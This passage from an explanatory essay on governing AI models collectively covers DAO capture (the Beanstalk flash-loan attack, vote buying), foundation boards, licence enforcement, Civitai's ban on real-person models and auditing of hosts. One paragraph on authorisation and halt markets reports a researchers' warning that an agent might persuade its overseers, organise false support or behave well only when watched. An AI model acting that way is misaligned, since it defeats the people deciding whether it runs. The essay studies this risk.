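Oddly, one panel did much better than weights designed to reproduce the average panel. Sana and colleagues got the same ranking when they shortened the training, which ruled out the explanation that the panel's smaller dataset had simply changed the model more. But they drew only one panel for these tests, and another might have done worse. Part of the 52 per cent may also be unrelated to demographics, because the unweighted version counted every comparison equally, which gave prolific raters more influence, whereas the weighted version gave them no extra influence.

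The panel was less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members came from the study's American group. Most of the rest stood in for Americans of the same age, religion and so on. An AI judge also decided which answers fitted the constitution, and the people who wrote that constitution had passed a screening for familiarity with AI. The results make reweighting look promising as a low-effort correction for an unrepresentative pool, but it cannot add the views of people missing from the pool or make the raters better informed.

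### Participation by the many or representation by a few

A lottery can look like giving up on participation. If 25 translators decide about the leaflets, the other 275 lose even their small chance of affecting the result, and they cannot vote the panel out. The panellists will also change their minds as they learn, which is the panel's purpose, but they may then no longer think like the members they represent. Those members have to accept the outcome of a discussion they did not hear.

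Defenders of sortition can reply that the realistic alternative is also rule by a few. About five people decided the average dxDAO proposal, and they had chosen themselves. A lottery gives everyone a fair chance of a place. In a small group, most people will eventually serve. If the translators draw three panels a year, a member can expect a seat about once every four years. This reply is much weaker for a platform with a billion users, where the average wait would be more than 80,000 years even if 1,000 users were drawn every month.

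The translators could keep some participation by the wider membership if a panel drafted the rule and its exceptions, and the rule took effect unless 30 members asked for a full vote within a month. Members could then reject the rule by majority vote, provided at least 75 of them voted against it. The contract should set out this procedure before anyone votes, so that the host cannot object to the turnout only when it dislikes the result.

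## Capture

Binding authority makes a collective more useful to its members, but it also gives outsiders a reason to take it over. The translators' contract makes their host follow the members' votes, so a political party that wants to use the model for its leaflets can try to win the vote instead of persuading the host. The ban on political advertising passed by 36 votes to 27, and ten new members voting against it would have been enough to defeat it.

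Capture occurs when a person or organization whose interests differ from the members' controls a collective's decisions. Losing a fair vote isn't capture. If 160 members allow the leaflets because they need the work, the members have still made the decision, and the 140 who object can campaign to reverse it. Expert leadership isn't capture either. An engineer may persuade nearly everyone that the model cannot tell a leaflet from a newspaper's copy of a manifesto, but the members can ask another engineer or ignore her. If she secretly works for the party's advertising agency, her influence starts to look like capture.

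An outside party can take control of a stakeholder collective by buying votes, deciding what the members vote on, paying for the organisation that hosts the collective, or filling the membership with fake people or real ones who follow the outsider's instructions.

### Buying votes

Suppose the cooperative issues 1,000 governance tokens in proportion to the work each member contributed, and ten prolific translators hold 400 of them. All ten vote, but only a fifth of the other 600 tokens do. The ten then cast 400 of 520 votes, or 77 per cent. If a group that always votes holds a share h of the tokens, and a share t of the remaining tokens is voted, the group's share of the votes is:

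h / (h + t(1 − h))

The other members could outvote the ten only by voting more than two thirds of their own tokens, all on the same side. If members outside a group voted only one fifth of their tokens, the group would need just 17 per cent of all tokens for a majority.

The ten have not captured anything yet, since they may want what everyone else wants. But an advertising agency now has to win over only ten people, or buy about 170 tokens. Many real DAOs are easier to capture. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) examined 26 DAOs and found that on average only 5 per cent of all tokens were used in recent votes. More members can vote when they notice an attack, but most of these DAOs require holders to assign their voting power before a vote opens, so those who notice too late to do this cannot help.

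Compound, a lending platform, had this problem in July 2024. According to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), buyers using 29 blockchain wallets had accumulated its tokens over four months. People on the governance forum thought the buyers held about 325,000 tokens, but the actual total was more than 680,000. The buyers' first two proposals failed, and fewer people voted against each new one, probably because they expected it to fail too. On the third, votes came in during the last 34 minutes, the final one eight minutes before the close, and the proposal passed. Compound's members later gave someone the power to veto such proposals. The veto protects them from a late rush of votes, but it also gives people a reason to try to capture whoever holds it.

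A buyer does not need to own tokens to control votes. Feichtinger and colleagues describe Paladin Lending, a service through which holders rent out their voting rights while keeping their tokens. Votes may also be cheap. A translator who would pay 100 euros to get her way may value her single vote among 300 at only about 5 euros. An agency that offered 10 euros per vote could buy a majority of 151 for 1,510 euros. Each seller would think she had gained, but together they would have given the agency control of the cooperative.

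### Large and small token holders

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study in *Management Science*, models the conflict between one large holder, or "whale", and many small ones. The whale can pass a proposal that benefits it privately but lowers the platform's value for everyone. It has to weigh that private gain against the fall in the value of its own tokens and the cost of buying enough extra tokens to win. Each purchase raises the price of the next.

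Suppose the translators' tokens are worth 300,000 euros in total, and that allowing political advertising would drive away other clients and reduce this by a fifth. A token holder who also owns an advertising agency needs half the tokens to allow it. Suppose also that buying x per cent of the tokens costs 50x² euros more than they are worth. Leaving out the cost of selling the tokens later, which the study includes, the agency owner would need these gains from the advertising work:

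| Tokens already held | Loss on those tokens | Extra cost of reaching half | Gain needed for the takeover to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €6,000 | €80,000 | €86,000 |
| 45% | €27,000 | €1,250 | €28,250 |
| 90% | €54,000 | €0 | €54,000 |

The most dangerous holder is the one in the middle, who is close to a majority but would bear less than half the damage.

The researchers tested the model on 570 DAOs, using votes from July 2020 to September 2024. The three largest voters cast 68 per cent of the votes on average. To measure concentration, the researchers squared each voter's share and added the results, which gives 1 if one person casts every vote and nearly 0 if thousands of people cast equal shares. They report that an increase of one standard deviation in this index went with 3.9 percentage points less growth in the platform's deposits the following week. That figure seems to leave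 out the part of their equation that weakens the effect as concentration rises. With that part included, the equation gives about 2 points at the average level of concentration.

Even 2 points a week is a lot, but whales may not account for all of it. A platform in trouble may lose its small voters before its deposits, which would also make voting look more concentrated just before a decline. To deal with such problems, the researchers used the changes in concentration that followed airdrops, in which a DAO gives away tokens, and got similar results. This helps only partly, because DAOs may time airdrops for when they expect to grow.

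The study also examines several remedies. Airdrops lowered the concentration index by about 0.07, from an average of 0.32. As the model predicts, hard-to-trade tokens were associated with faster growth. This held only where the top three voters cast less than half the votes, because whales who already have a majority don't need to buy more.

The remedy with the largest reported effect is staking, in which voters lock up their tokens, often for longer if they want more votes. A large holder that must keep its tokens after a harmful vote shares in the damage. Deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points a week faster in DAOs with staking. Compounded over a year, even the lower figure would make a platform about 17 times as large as it would otherwise have been, so staking alone can hardly have a lasting effect of this size. Locking up tokens can also increase the measured deposits. The number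 of users, which locking does not inflate in this way, still grew 3.5 to 5.7 points faster.

Staking puts the value of an attacker's tokens at risk. That should discourage an investor, but a political party that expects the leaflets to win it an election would accept losing a few thousand euros' worth of translators' tokens. The cooperative's simpler remedy is to forbid members to sell their votes.

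### The Beanstalk takeover

On 17 April 2022, an attacker controlled Beanstalk, a DAO, for a single transaction. Beanstalk ran a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, and gave voting power to people who deposited money in the project. An emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal after 24 hours, so that members could fix urgent problems.

The attacker submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine but contained code that would send the project's assets to the attacker. After the 24 hours passed, the attacker took out a flash loan of about a billion dollars. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction, or the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

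The attacker deposited the borrowed money and immediately received votes for it, since Beanstalk had no minimum holding period. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts the attacker's share at about 80 per cent of all voting power. The attacker then used the emergency procedure to pass the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan. Nobody could vote against it, because all of this happened in one transaction.

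Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' statement, puts the theft at about $77 million, and Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million. A security firm had audited Beanstalk's code, but according to The Paypers, the developers introduced the weakness after the audit. The developers shut down voting and offered to let the attacker keep a tenth of the money if they returned the rest. Beanstalk's stablecoin fell to about 6.5 cents, according to Fortune (2022). Beanstalk later added a wallet that requires several people's signatures, so that a vote alone could no longer move the money.

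Much of this could not happen to a generative model. Beanstalk's code carried out the vote automatically, whereas the translators' host has 30 days to apply a new rule and would probably notice if somebody acquired 80 per cent of the votes overnight. The members could also reverse a bad rule later. But publishing the weights would be as hard to undo as a theft, so a decision to publish them should require a long delay and a second vote.

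A model is more exposed in other ways. Beanstalk's users knew within hours that their money was gone. If a captured cooperative quietly added an exemption for "civic communication", the leaflets might go out for months before anyone outside the committee noticed. An attacker could also profit without harming the members financially, so the members could not rely on a falling token price as a warning.

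### Controlling the agenda

Even when votes are fair and honestly counted, a party with few votes can get its way if it decides what people vote on and in what order. In the translators' three-way split, majorities prefer a ban to a label, a label to free use, and free use to a ban. A chair who wants free use can first put the ban against the label. The ban wins, then loses to free use. A chair who wants the ban can start with the label against free use. The label wins, then loses to the ban.

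An organiser can also leave questions out. OpenAI chose the prompts for its 2025 study, which was not capture because nobody had promised the participants control of the agenda. Letting the organiser choose the questions would be dangerous in a body that claims to govern a model.

Attackers without a chair's powers can hide a malicious proposal among meaningless ones or disguise it as harmless. In 2023 somebody bought enough tokens in Synthetify, an inactive DAO, to submit proposals, and posted more than 20 meaningless ones over two months. After seeing that nobody else voted, the attacker hid code in another proposal and took the DAO's money. At Tornado Cash, a service for making private payments, members approved a proposal that looked like an earlier harmless one but let its author replace the code after the vote.

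Feichtinger and colleagues found that attacks like these account for many of the 28 incidents they collected. Fourteen involved control of tokens, nine exploited voters' behaviour or the websites they used, nine exploited faulty code and four involved bribery, with some incidents counted more than once. Security audits, however, looked almost entirely for faulty code. The translators' equivalent of an audit would be a plain description of every proposal, written by someone other than its author, with examples of requests the model would start or stop accepting.

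### Company seats on foundation boards

Open-source foundations usually depend on fees from companies. The Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024) allow each Platinum member, the most senior class, to appoint one director, up to 20 in total. Gold members together elect three directors, and Silver members elect one. The board may appoint up to five more, including one from the foundation's Technical Advisory Board. If every seat is full, companies choose 24 of the 29 directors. Platinum directors must work for the company that appointed them or sit on its board, and the company can replace them at any time. Non-profits and government bodies can join only as associates, who have no vote.

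Individuals used to have a small share of this power. Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board* reports that people who paid $99 a year had elected two directors, while a Platinum member paid $500,000 and a Gold member $100,000. In 2016 the foundation removed individual members' right to elect directors. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* reports that it did so without an announcement, and points out that the change increased the power of the companies that provide most of the money.

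Whether this counts as capture depends on whom the foundation is meant to represent. Legally, the Linux Foundation is a trade association, so a board chosen by companies represents its voting members quite well. Programmers who think of it as a community body have more reason to object. The bylaws limit each corporate group to two directors, which guards against a takeover by one company but does much less to stop companies with a shared interest from outvoting everyone else. The arrangement is not unusual. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, also gives each Platinum member a board seat.

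The foundation's AI projects leave technical plans to committees and set no rules on use, so a seat on its board does not let a company choose what a model may do. If the translators handed their model to a foundation that did set such rules, they should worry about who funds it as well as who sits on its board. A body that gets a third of its income from advertising firms may avoid banning political advertising even if none of those firms asks it to.

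### The Open Source Initiative's 2025 election

The Open Source Initiative lets individual members and affiliated organisations vote on some of its board seats. In the 2025 election, Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana ran on a joint reform platform. According to a petition quoted by FOSS Force (2025), their most significant proposal was to repeal the new Open Source AI Definition. The Initiative excluded Kuhn, Fontana and a third candidate, Bentley Hensel, before it published the results.

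The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) explains that two candidates had not signed the current board agreement and that the third had returned it after the deadline. Kuhn (2025), in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, objects that the Initiative demanded the signatures within 47 hours after voting had closed, before it told the candidates the results, and that it had never done so in earlier elections. Fontana had asked about the agreement at the candidates' orientation and was told that candidates did not need to sign it.

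The two sides also disagree about whether Kuhn and Fontana signed. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* (2025) reports that Kuhn considered his signature sufficient and accused the Initiative of tampering with the ballots. Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Initiative, replied that the two had signed a different agreement from the one that the board had sent them and that everyone else had signed. Kuhn and Fontana had campaigned to revise that agreement, so its wording mattered to both sides.

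If the board used the condition to keep out its critics, incumbents were controlling the agenda. The timing somewhat supports that suspicion, and FOSS Force argues that an earlier mistake about the number of seats was reason enough to restart the election. But a board may reasonably require every director to accept the same duties, and Hensel was not part of the joint platform. The Initiative later said it had found weaknesses in its procedures and would ask future candidates to sign an agreement when they are nominated. That would fix the timing problem, but it doesn't show what the board's motives were.

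The uncounted votes might show whether the exclusions changed the result. Affiliates cast only 48 ballots for two seats under a transferable vote system, so a candidate needed about 16 votes to be sure of a seat. In July 2025, Kuhn was still asking the Initiative to release the full results. Even if both reformers had won, they would have needed other directors' support to repeal the definition.

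### A simulated attack on a constitution

Beltoft and colleagues simulated a public process for writing a model's constitution to test how many hostile citizens it could withstand. A thousand citizens propose rules, and a committee of 50 accepts or rejects them. Developers hold 25 seats, and a lottery among the citizens fills the other 25. Every rule is either harmful or harmless, but the committee cannot see which. Honest members judge a rule correctly 85 per cent of the time, while hostile members deliberately vote the wrong way 95 per cent of the time. A rule passes if at least half the committee supports it.

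The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90 per cent of the adopted rules were harmless. When hostile citizens proposed harmful rules, at least 95 per cent of runs succeeded as long as those citizens made up no more than 55 per cent of the population. The researchers therefore describe the constitution as stable with half the citizens hostile, if 75 per cent of the committee acts in good faith.

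The 75 per cent consists of all the developers and about half the citizens on the committee, because the researchers assume that every developer is honest. The voting probabilities make it possible to work out how much depends on this:

| Committee | Average votes for a harmful rule | Average votes for a harmless rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 honest developers, half the citizens hostile | 17.5 | 32.5 |
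| No developers, half the citizens hostile | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 25 hostile developers, all the citizens honest | 27.5 | 22.5 |

A rule needs 25 votes. Without the honest developers, the committee would usually adopt harmful rules and reject harmless ones. It would do the same if the developers were hostile, even if every citizen were honest. In the researchers' own tests with at least three quarters of the citizens hostile, committees also adopted almost nothing but harmful rules when developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, but performed almost perfectly when developers held three quarters. The researchers acknowledge that using developers' seats as protection reduces citizens' power.

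We can therefore learn something from the simulation about how trusted developers might protect a constitution from the public, but not about how the public might protect it from developers. When a company builds the model, the company's interests are the most likely to conflict with the public's. The researchers had a publicly funded national model in mind. It is more reasonable to assume that developers are honest in that case, though a government can also want a model to favour it.

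Two simplifications make the attackers weaker and their rules easier to judge than they would be in practice. Hostile citizens act independently, whereas a political party would tell its supporters what to propose and when. Each rule also has a correct answer, unlike a rule on political advertising. The translators who want the leaflets are not malicious members voting for harm, and a process that treated them as malicious would itself be open to abuse.

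The simulation also included attackers who flooded the committee with false claims that a rule was disputed. The process withstood the attackers until they exceeded 80 per cent of the population, but the backlog grew, and on average only 40 per cent of the harmless proposals made it into the constitution. Even without attackers, the committee ended with 465 items waiting. A company that prefers the existing rules can benefit from delay, and can cause it without hostile votes.

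### One person, one vote

Giving each member one vote removes the advantage of holding more tokens. The ten translators with 40 per cent of the tokens would have about 3 per cent of the votes. They might think this unfair, since they did 40 per cent of the work, and they could threaten to leave and withhold future translations. But an agency could no longer gain control by buying tokens. It would have to invent, recruit or pay members.

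Capture by invented members is the easiest kind to stop. Ford describes events where the organisers close the doors at a set time and give each person inside one voting credential as they leave. If events everywhere close their doors at the same moment, nobody can collect two. A cooperative of 300 needs this less, because it can check each applicant's identity and published translations. Such checks would be much harder for a collective governing a chatbot with a billion users, and strict ones would exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

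Identity checks don't stop real people from voting as instructed, as the hired members on the Idena network did. Ford proposes giving every voter one real credential and some fake ones in a private booth. The fake ones appear to work, but the system ignores votes cast with them. A member can then sell a fake credential or show it to a bullying employer, and neither the buyer nor the employer can tell that it is fake. In a study of this system, 96 per cent of participants understood what fake credentials were for, but only 53 per cent said they would create one in real life. A vote buyer who knows that many credentials are fake should still offer less for each.

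The party could still persuade 40 genuine translators to join just before a vote. A six-month wait before new members can vote would make that harder. This is rather like staking, except that members commit time instead of money. The wait would also keep honest newcomers from voting.

### Authorisation and halt markets

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a system that takes account of how strongly people feel without letting the richest decide. It governs a deployed AI agent through two markets. People who want the agent to run spend a special currency on the authorisation market, and people who want it stopped spend theirs on the halt market. For each side, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total:

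support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

In the researchers' example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, 20 in total, and one opponent contributes 36. Although the supporters contribute less, their support comes to (5 × √4)² = 100, against 36 for the opponent, so the agent may run.

An agent needs a minimum level of support and a clear lead over the opposition to start running. The minimum is meant to prevent a small group from capturing the agent when there is little opposition. Once running, the agent can continue with a smaller lead, so it doesn't switch on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly. Greater support gives it more computing time, up to a safety limit that contributors cannot raise.

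But the formula makes fake identities more valuable. If the opponent splits the 36 units among nine false accounts of 4 units each, the opposition rises from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324, and the agent stops. Under ordinary token voting, splitting tokens between accounts gains nothing. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system has already verified that every participant is a distinct human. Even then, the opponent could get the same result by sharing the units with eight friends who vote the same way.

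Chandra and colleagues also warn that the agent may influence the people who decide whether it runs, a danger that other voting systems for public projects do not have. It could persuade them directly, organise false support or behave well only while they are watching. The researchers suggest that an independent check of what the agent did should settle claims of harm, but they describe the problem as unsolved. Their proposal is a mathematical model that they have not tried on a real community.

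They think it suits agents with a defined group of stakeholders, reversible effects and verifiable results, such as one that allocates electricity on a local grid. They rule out general consumer chatbots and rate a cooperative's commercial agent as a moderate fit. For the translators, the main drawback is that the markets decide whether and how much an agent runs, not what it may write. Members who object to campaign leaflets could stop them only by stopping the novels and instruction manuals too, unless the cooperative ran political work on a separate agent. That agent could have its own markets, but the party would then have a strong incentive to recruit allies to spend in them.

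## Enforcement

Suppose the ban on political advertising survives every attempt to capture the vote. A few months later, one of the translators finds a Polish campaign leaflet in her letterbox, containing an odd turn of phrase that she remembers from her own work in the pool.

Enforcement means detecting a breach of a rule, attributing it to someone and imposing a remedy. The leaflet may not be a breach, since a person or another model could have written it. If the cooperative's model did write it, a client may have lied about the job, the host may have ignored the ban, or a member may have run a copy at home. The cooperative has to find out who was responsible before it can cancel the client's contract, take the host to the arbitrator or sue the member.

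If the model runs only on the host's machines, the host's records should show who ordered the leaflet. But anyone might have produced it on a laptop if the cooperative has published the weights. A watermark, a hidden pattern that shows which model made something, could help with attribution. However, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of image models that imitate real people, warns that users who download a model may be able to remove its watermarking.

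### Suing under a licence

Normally only the licensor, the party that gave the permission, can sue over a broken licence. For the translators, this would be the cooperative, if it is a legal person and holds the rights. A voter who received the leaflet would usually have no claim. Serpentine's company exists partly so that somebody can enforce the choral licence. BLOOM's licensor is a volunteer project that has ended, and it is unclear which of its former members would take legal action.

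A licensor can sue for infringement of copyright or for breach of contract. In 2008 a US appeals court decided *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over free software for model railways. The licence required anyone who passed the software on to credit its authors and describe any changes. The court held that breaking such conditions could infringe copyright, even though the authors charged nothing. A copyright claim also works against people who never agreed to the licence.

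However, copyright may not protect a model's weights, since a computer calculates them. Without copyright, the licensor may have only a contract claim, and only against people who accepted the licence. A campaign worker who got the weights from a friend on a memory stick may not have accepted it.

Even a successful claim may bring little money, because contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a cooperative that gives its model away loses no fee when somebody misuses it. A court order to stop the misuse would be more valuable, unless the election is already over. The judge would also have to decide whether the leaflet counts as political advertising. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with legal experts who found even ordinary software licences hard to interpret, partly because of ambiguous terms and a lack of clear precedent.

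### How licence terms get lost

Jewitt and colleagues also measured how often licence terms disappear as people build on one another's work. They collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to April 2025. They then searched for 9,112 popular models in code on GitHub. After excluding repositories that mentioned a model without running it, they had 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models.

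They compared the licences at both ends of each link and counted a violation if the later licence was incompatible with the earlier one.

| Link | Links compared | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 13,921 | 17.5% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 128,568 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 50,977 | 25.0% |

Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict uses, were the least likely to carry over from a model to an application. When a model had such a licence, the application kept one of the same kind only 0.4 per cent of the time. Most of these applications had a permissive licence instead, and this pattern accounts for 30 per cent of all links between models and applications. Copyleft licences such as the GPL carried over 25.3 per cent of the time, perhaps because programmers have had decades to get used to them.

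These figures count mismatched licences, not forbidden uses. A program that uses BLOOM to summarise recipes breaks none of the 13 bans, whatever licence its author chose. Many programs contain only a model's name and download the model from Hugging Face when they run, so the programmer may not have passed on the model at all. The rate also depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assume that an application must include the model's original terms. When they used a European Commission compatibility tool that does not cover the special terms of AI licences, the rate for models and applications fell from 35.5 to 3.2 per cent.

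Losing the terms still matters, because people are unlikely to obey a ban they have never seen. A company that finds an application under the MIT licence will probably assume it can use everything inside for any purpose. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could fix 86.4 per cent of the violations at this stage by choosing a different licence for the application. That would show users the terms again but would not ensure that they follow them.

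According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), 65.0 per cent of the models and 74.7 per cent of the datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag, and no existing tool can automatically check a whole chain from dataset to application. Even a tag may not be enough. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that a licence's permissions and conditions are in its text, so a tag without the text leaves the legal position ambiguous. That study looked at permissive licences, where the missing conditions mostly concern credit. With a use-restricting licence, the missing text would include the list of banned uses.

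### Likeness law and removal requests

Some breaches of a collective's rules also break the law, so people outside the collective can act on them. Likeness law lets a person object when others exploit an imitation of their voice or face. In 1988 a US appeals court held that the singer Bette Midler could sue over a Ford commercial in which another singer imitated her. A Tennessee law that took effect in 2024 also covers people who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission.

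Likeness rights belong to the person imitated, or sometimes to heirs or a record company, not to a collective such as the Holly+ token holders. Likeness law would not help the translators, because their leaflet doesn't imitate anyone.

Requesting removal is quicker than suing. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires many websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Under Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), for example, the person depicted or an authorised representative emails the subscription site, which removes the image and takes reasonable steps to find similar copies and prevent new uploads. However, the person must first discover the image, and removing it doesn't change the model that made it.

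### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) uses data on 231,252 models published there by January 2025. Most were adapters, small files that change what a larger image model produces, for example by teaching it somebody's face. In the data, 33,804 adapters, about 15 per cent, were marked as imitating real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that making such a model now takes little time, computing power or expertise.

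Civitai had some protections for the people depicted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the site's "bounties", requests in which users offer a reward for a model or image. Some bounties for a real person's likeness carried a notice that allowed only non-commercial, work-safe images and included instructions for the person or their lawyer to request removal. The removal process relied on people finding a page about themselves on a website they had probably never visited.

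Payment firms had much more influence. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, under pressure from them, Civitai first stopped users from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai's card processor still stopped handling its payments on 23 May 2025, according to LA Weekly.

The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced a ban on all models and images depicting real people, however innocent, and called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The site had to finish removing them within the week. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that Civitai also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe.

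The ban handled detection, attribution and remedy unevenly. Models of celebrities were easiest to detect because people recognise the names, and Maiberg notes that models of private individuals are much harder to spot. Attribution was simple in one sense, because each model belonged to an uploader's account. The remedy was to remove models from the site, which did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

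Users had time to make more copies because they had begun organising an archive before the ban, and uploaders kept access to their own files briefly afterwards. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that over 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, equal to about one in seven of the adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data. Other users moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, but 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art soon restricted such models too, again because of payment firms.

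The ban probably did some good, since a casual user who cannot find a model in a search may give up. But nobody had asked the people depicted or the site's users to vote on it. It applied regardless of context, so an artist who wanted to share a model of her own face would presumably have been barred from doing so. A payment firm could just as easily make a site remove something a community had voted to allow.

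Two months later, a licensor's rule had a similar effect. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, changed its use policy to prohibit sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its own image generator on 30 July. Stability AI did not have to sue, because Civitai was an identifiable business with a lot to lose. Somebody running the same models at home could ignore the policy. For a collective that publishes its weights, this suggests that a licence restricting use will work best against large hosting companies.

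### What certification can do

A group can certify the works it approves without having to stop copying. The translators' cooperative could digitally sign each approved translation with a secret key, a long number that only it holds, and publish a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. A political party could not forge a signature without the secret key. A trademark would also let the cooperative act against people who used its name falsely.

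But the party can leave the signature off. Readers learn something from a missing signature only if most genuine work is signed. Suppose 1,000 genuine translations and 50 false ones circulate. If the cooperative signs 200 of the genuine ones, 850 documents are unsigned, and about 6 per cent of those are false. If it signs 950, 100 documents are unsigned, and half of those are false.

Holly+ resembled the first case, since the DAO certified only a small share of the songs people made with the voice. If a song had no certificate, a listener could conclude very little about whether Herndon objected to it. Certification would have been more informative if the DAO had approved everything except the songs it found offensive, but its members would then have had to listen to thousands of songs.

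### Checking what the host does

A host can refuse a job immediately, but it is hard for the translators to know whether it does. They could require it to publish the standing instructions it gives the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them from then on. Publication lets outsiders spot a bad or missing instruction, but it does not prove that the model receives the published text or that every client's requests come with the same instructions.

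Logs, the records of what clients asked for and what the model produced, would show more. Nobody needs to read all of them. If a share p of jobs breaks the rule and an auditor reads n jobs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one job in a hundred is political advertising, an auditor who reads 100 jobs has a 63 per cent chance of finding some, and one who reads 300 has a 95 per cent chance. The calculation assumes the auditor chooses from complete records, but a host that wanted to hide the party's leaflets would leave them out. The cooperative could make this harder by numbering every job and comparing the log with the host's invoices. The auditor would also have to keep clients' documents confidential, so the members would see only the findings.

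Independent tests don't require access to records, because anyone who can use the model can send it requests and see what it does. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Weval, a service where people without technical training, such as doctors or community groups, can write tests for AI models. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes a test before Sri Lanka's local elections that year. Working with local groups, CIP asked chatbots practical questions about voting and found that most gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included the local context.

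CIP has also used Weval to study political bias in AI, a question closer to the translators' dispute. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define such bias, producing 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. There was over 70 per cent agreement across the political groups on what counts as bias. Outsiders can use the prompts and criteria to check repeatedly whether a model meets the public's preference, which Collective Constitutional AI never made possible for its 75 clauses.

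CIP says that Weval's tests influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025, but it gives no example of a company changing a particular model because of a result. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, so it is independent of any one company but has ties to the industry. It has also warned that language models are unreliable judges of other models' answers, so people should check at least a sample of the results.

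The translators could send their 50 forbidden and 50 permitted requests to the host every month through an ordinary client's account. This would reveal a host that had never applied the ban, or a filter that blocked the charity's appeal by mistake. It would not reveal a secret exemption for one party, because the host could give that party's account different instructions, though complete logs might reveal one. Neither method prevents violations by itself, and a collective without a contract could respond to a bad result only by publishing it.

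### Prompts that a community controls

*Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) describes a project in Montréal in which community groups, including organisations for older people, disabled people and immigrants, wrote a model's instructions. Participants wrote 443 prompts about streets, parks and other urban scenes, which paraphrasing and similar methods expanded to 3,317. The prompts are in a shared archive that records who changed what and why, so that a city using AI for planning could draw on them.

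Mushkani compared three ways of running the archive. Under the open rules, any registered contributor could add prompts. Under the curated rules, maintainers applied quotas for groups and topics, and accepted only prompts that passed a public checklist. The third version added a minority veto. Organisations representing affected groups could flag a harmful output, and the prompt behind it was then quarantined until someone reviewed it.

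Mushkani tested the prompts by having a language model choose between a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a compromise option on disputed planning questions. The model chose the compromise 24 per cent of the time with one person's strongly opinionated prompt, and 48 to 52 per cent of the time with the community's prompts. That range includes the open archive, which was only lightly moderated, so the change probably came from replacing one opinionated author rather than from the stricter rules. Mushkani acknowledges that a compromise is not always the best answer.

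The rules seem to have mattered more for satisfaction. On a scale from 1 to 7, community reviewers gave the single author's prompt an average of 4.35, the curated prompts 4.92, and the curated prompts with a veto 5.48. The average time to deal with a harmful output also fell, from 30.5 hours under the open rules to 11.8 with curation and 5.6 with the veto. These times come from a synthetic log of 50 incidents for each version, so they do not show how fast real volunteers would respond. The pilot was also small and used only one model.

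Mushkani proposes another way to enforce the community's wishes, the "prompt strike". Authors who object to how the city uses their prompts would temporarily withdraw them, making the service worse until the city responded. However, Mushkani also recommends releasing prompts under a Creative Commons licence, which is irrevocable, so a city that had saved copies could keep using them. The city would also have no duty to give in, since the proposed rules require it to recognise the archive only as "an advisory asset".

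### Union contracts for digital replicas

Performers can strike more effectively because film studios have traditionally needed them for each new performance. Digital replicas weaken that advantage because they can generate performances an actor never gave. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors and other performers, has used its bargaining power to control these replicas.

SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract, the *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, requires producers to tell performers, normally 48 hours in advance, that they want to create a digital replica. It also requires consent in a passage or document that the performer signs separately. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, the producer must describe the intended use in reasonable detail. If the replica appears in the film it was made for, the performer generally earns what they would have earned for doing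 the same work in person. After the performer's death, a producer who still needs consent must get it from the estate or the union.

Producers also need new consent for each project and cannot ask for consent to all future uses, apart from a narrow exception for planned series such as trilogies. This restricts performers too, but it protects them from bad bargains. An actor who badly needs a job can't sign away her likeness to get it, as she could under an individual licence.

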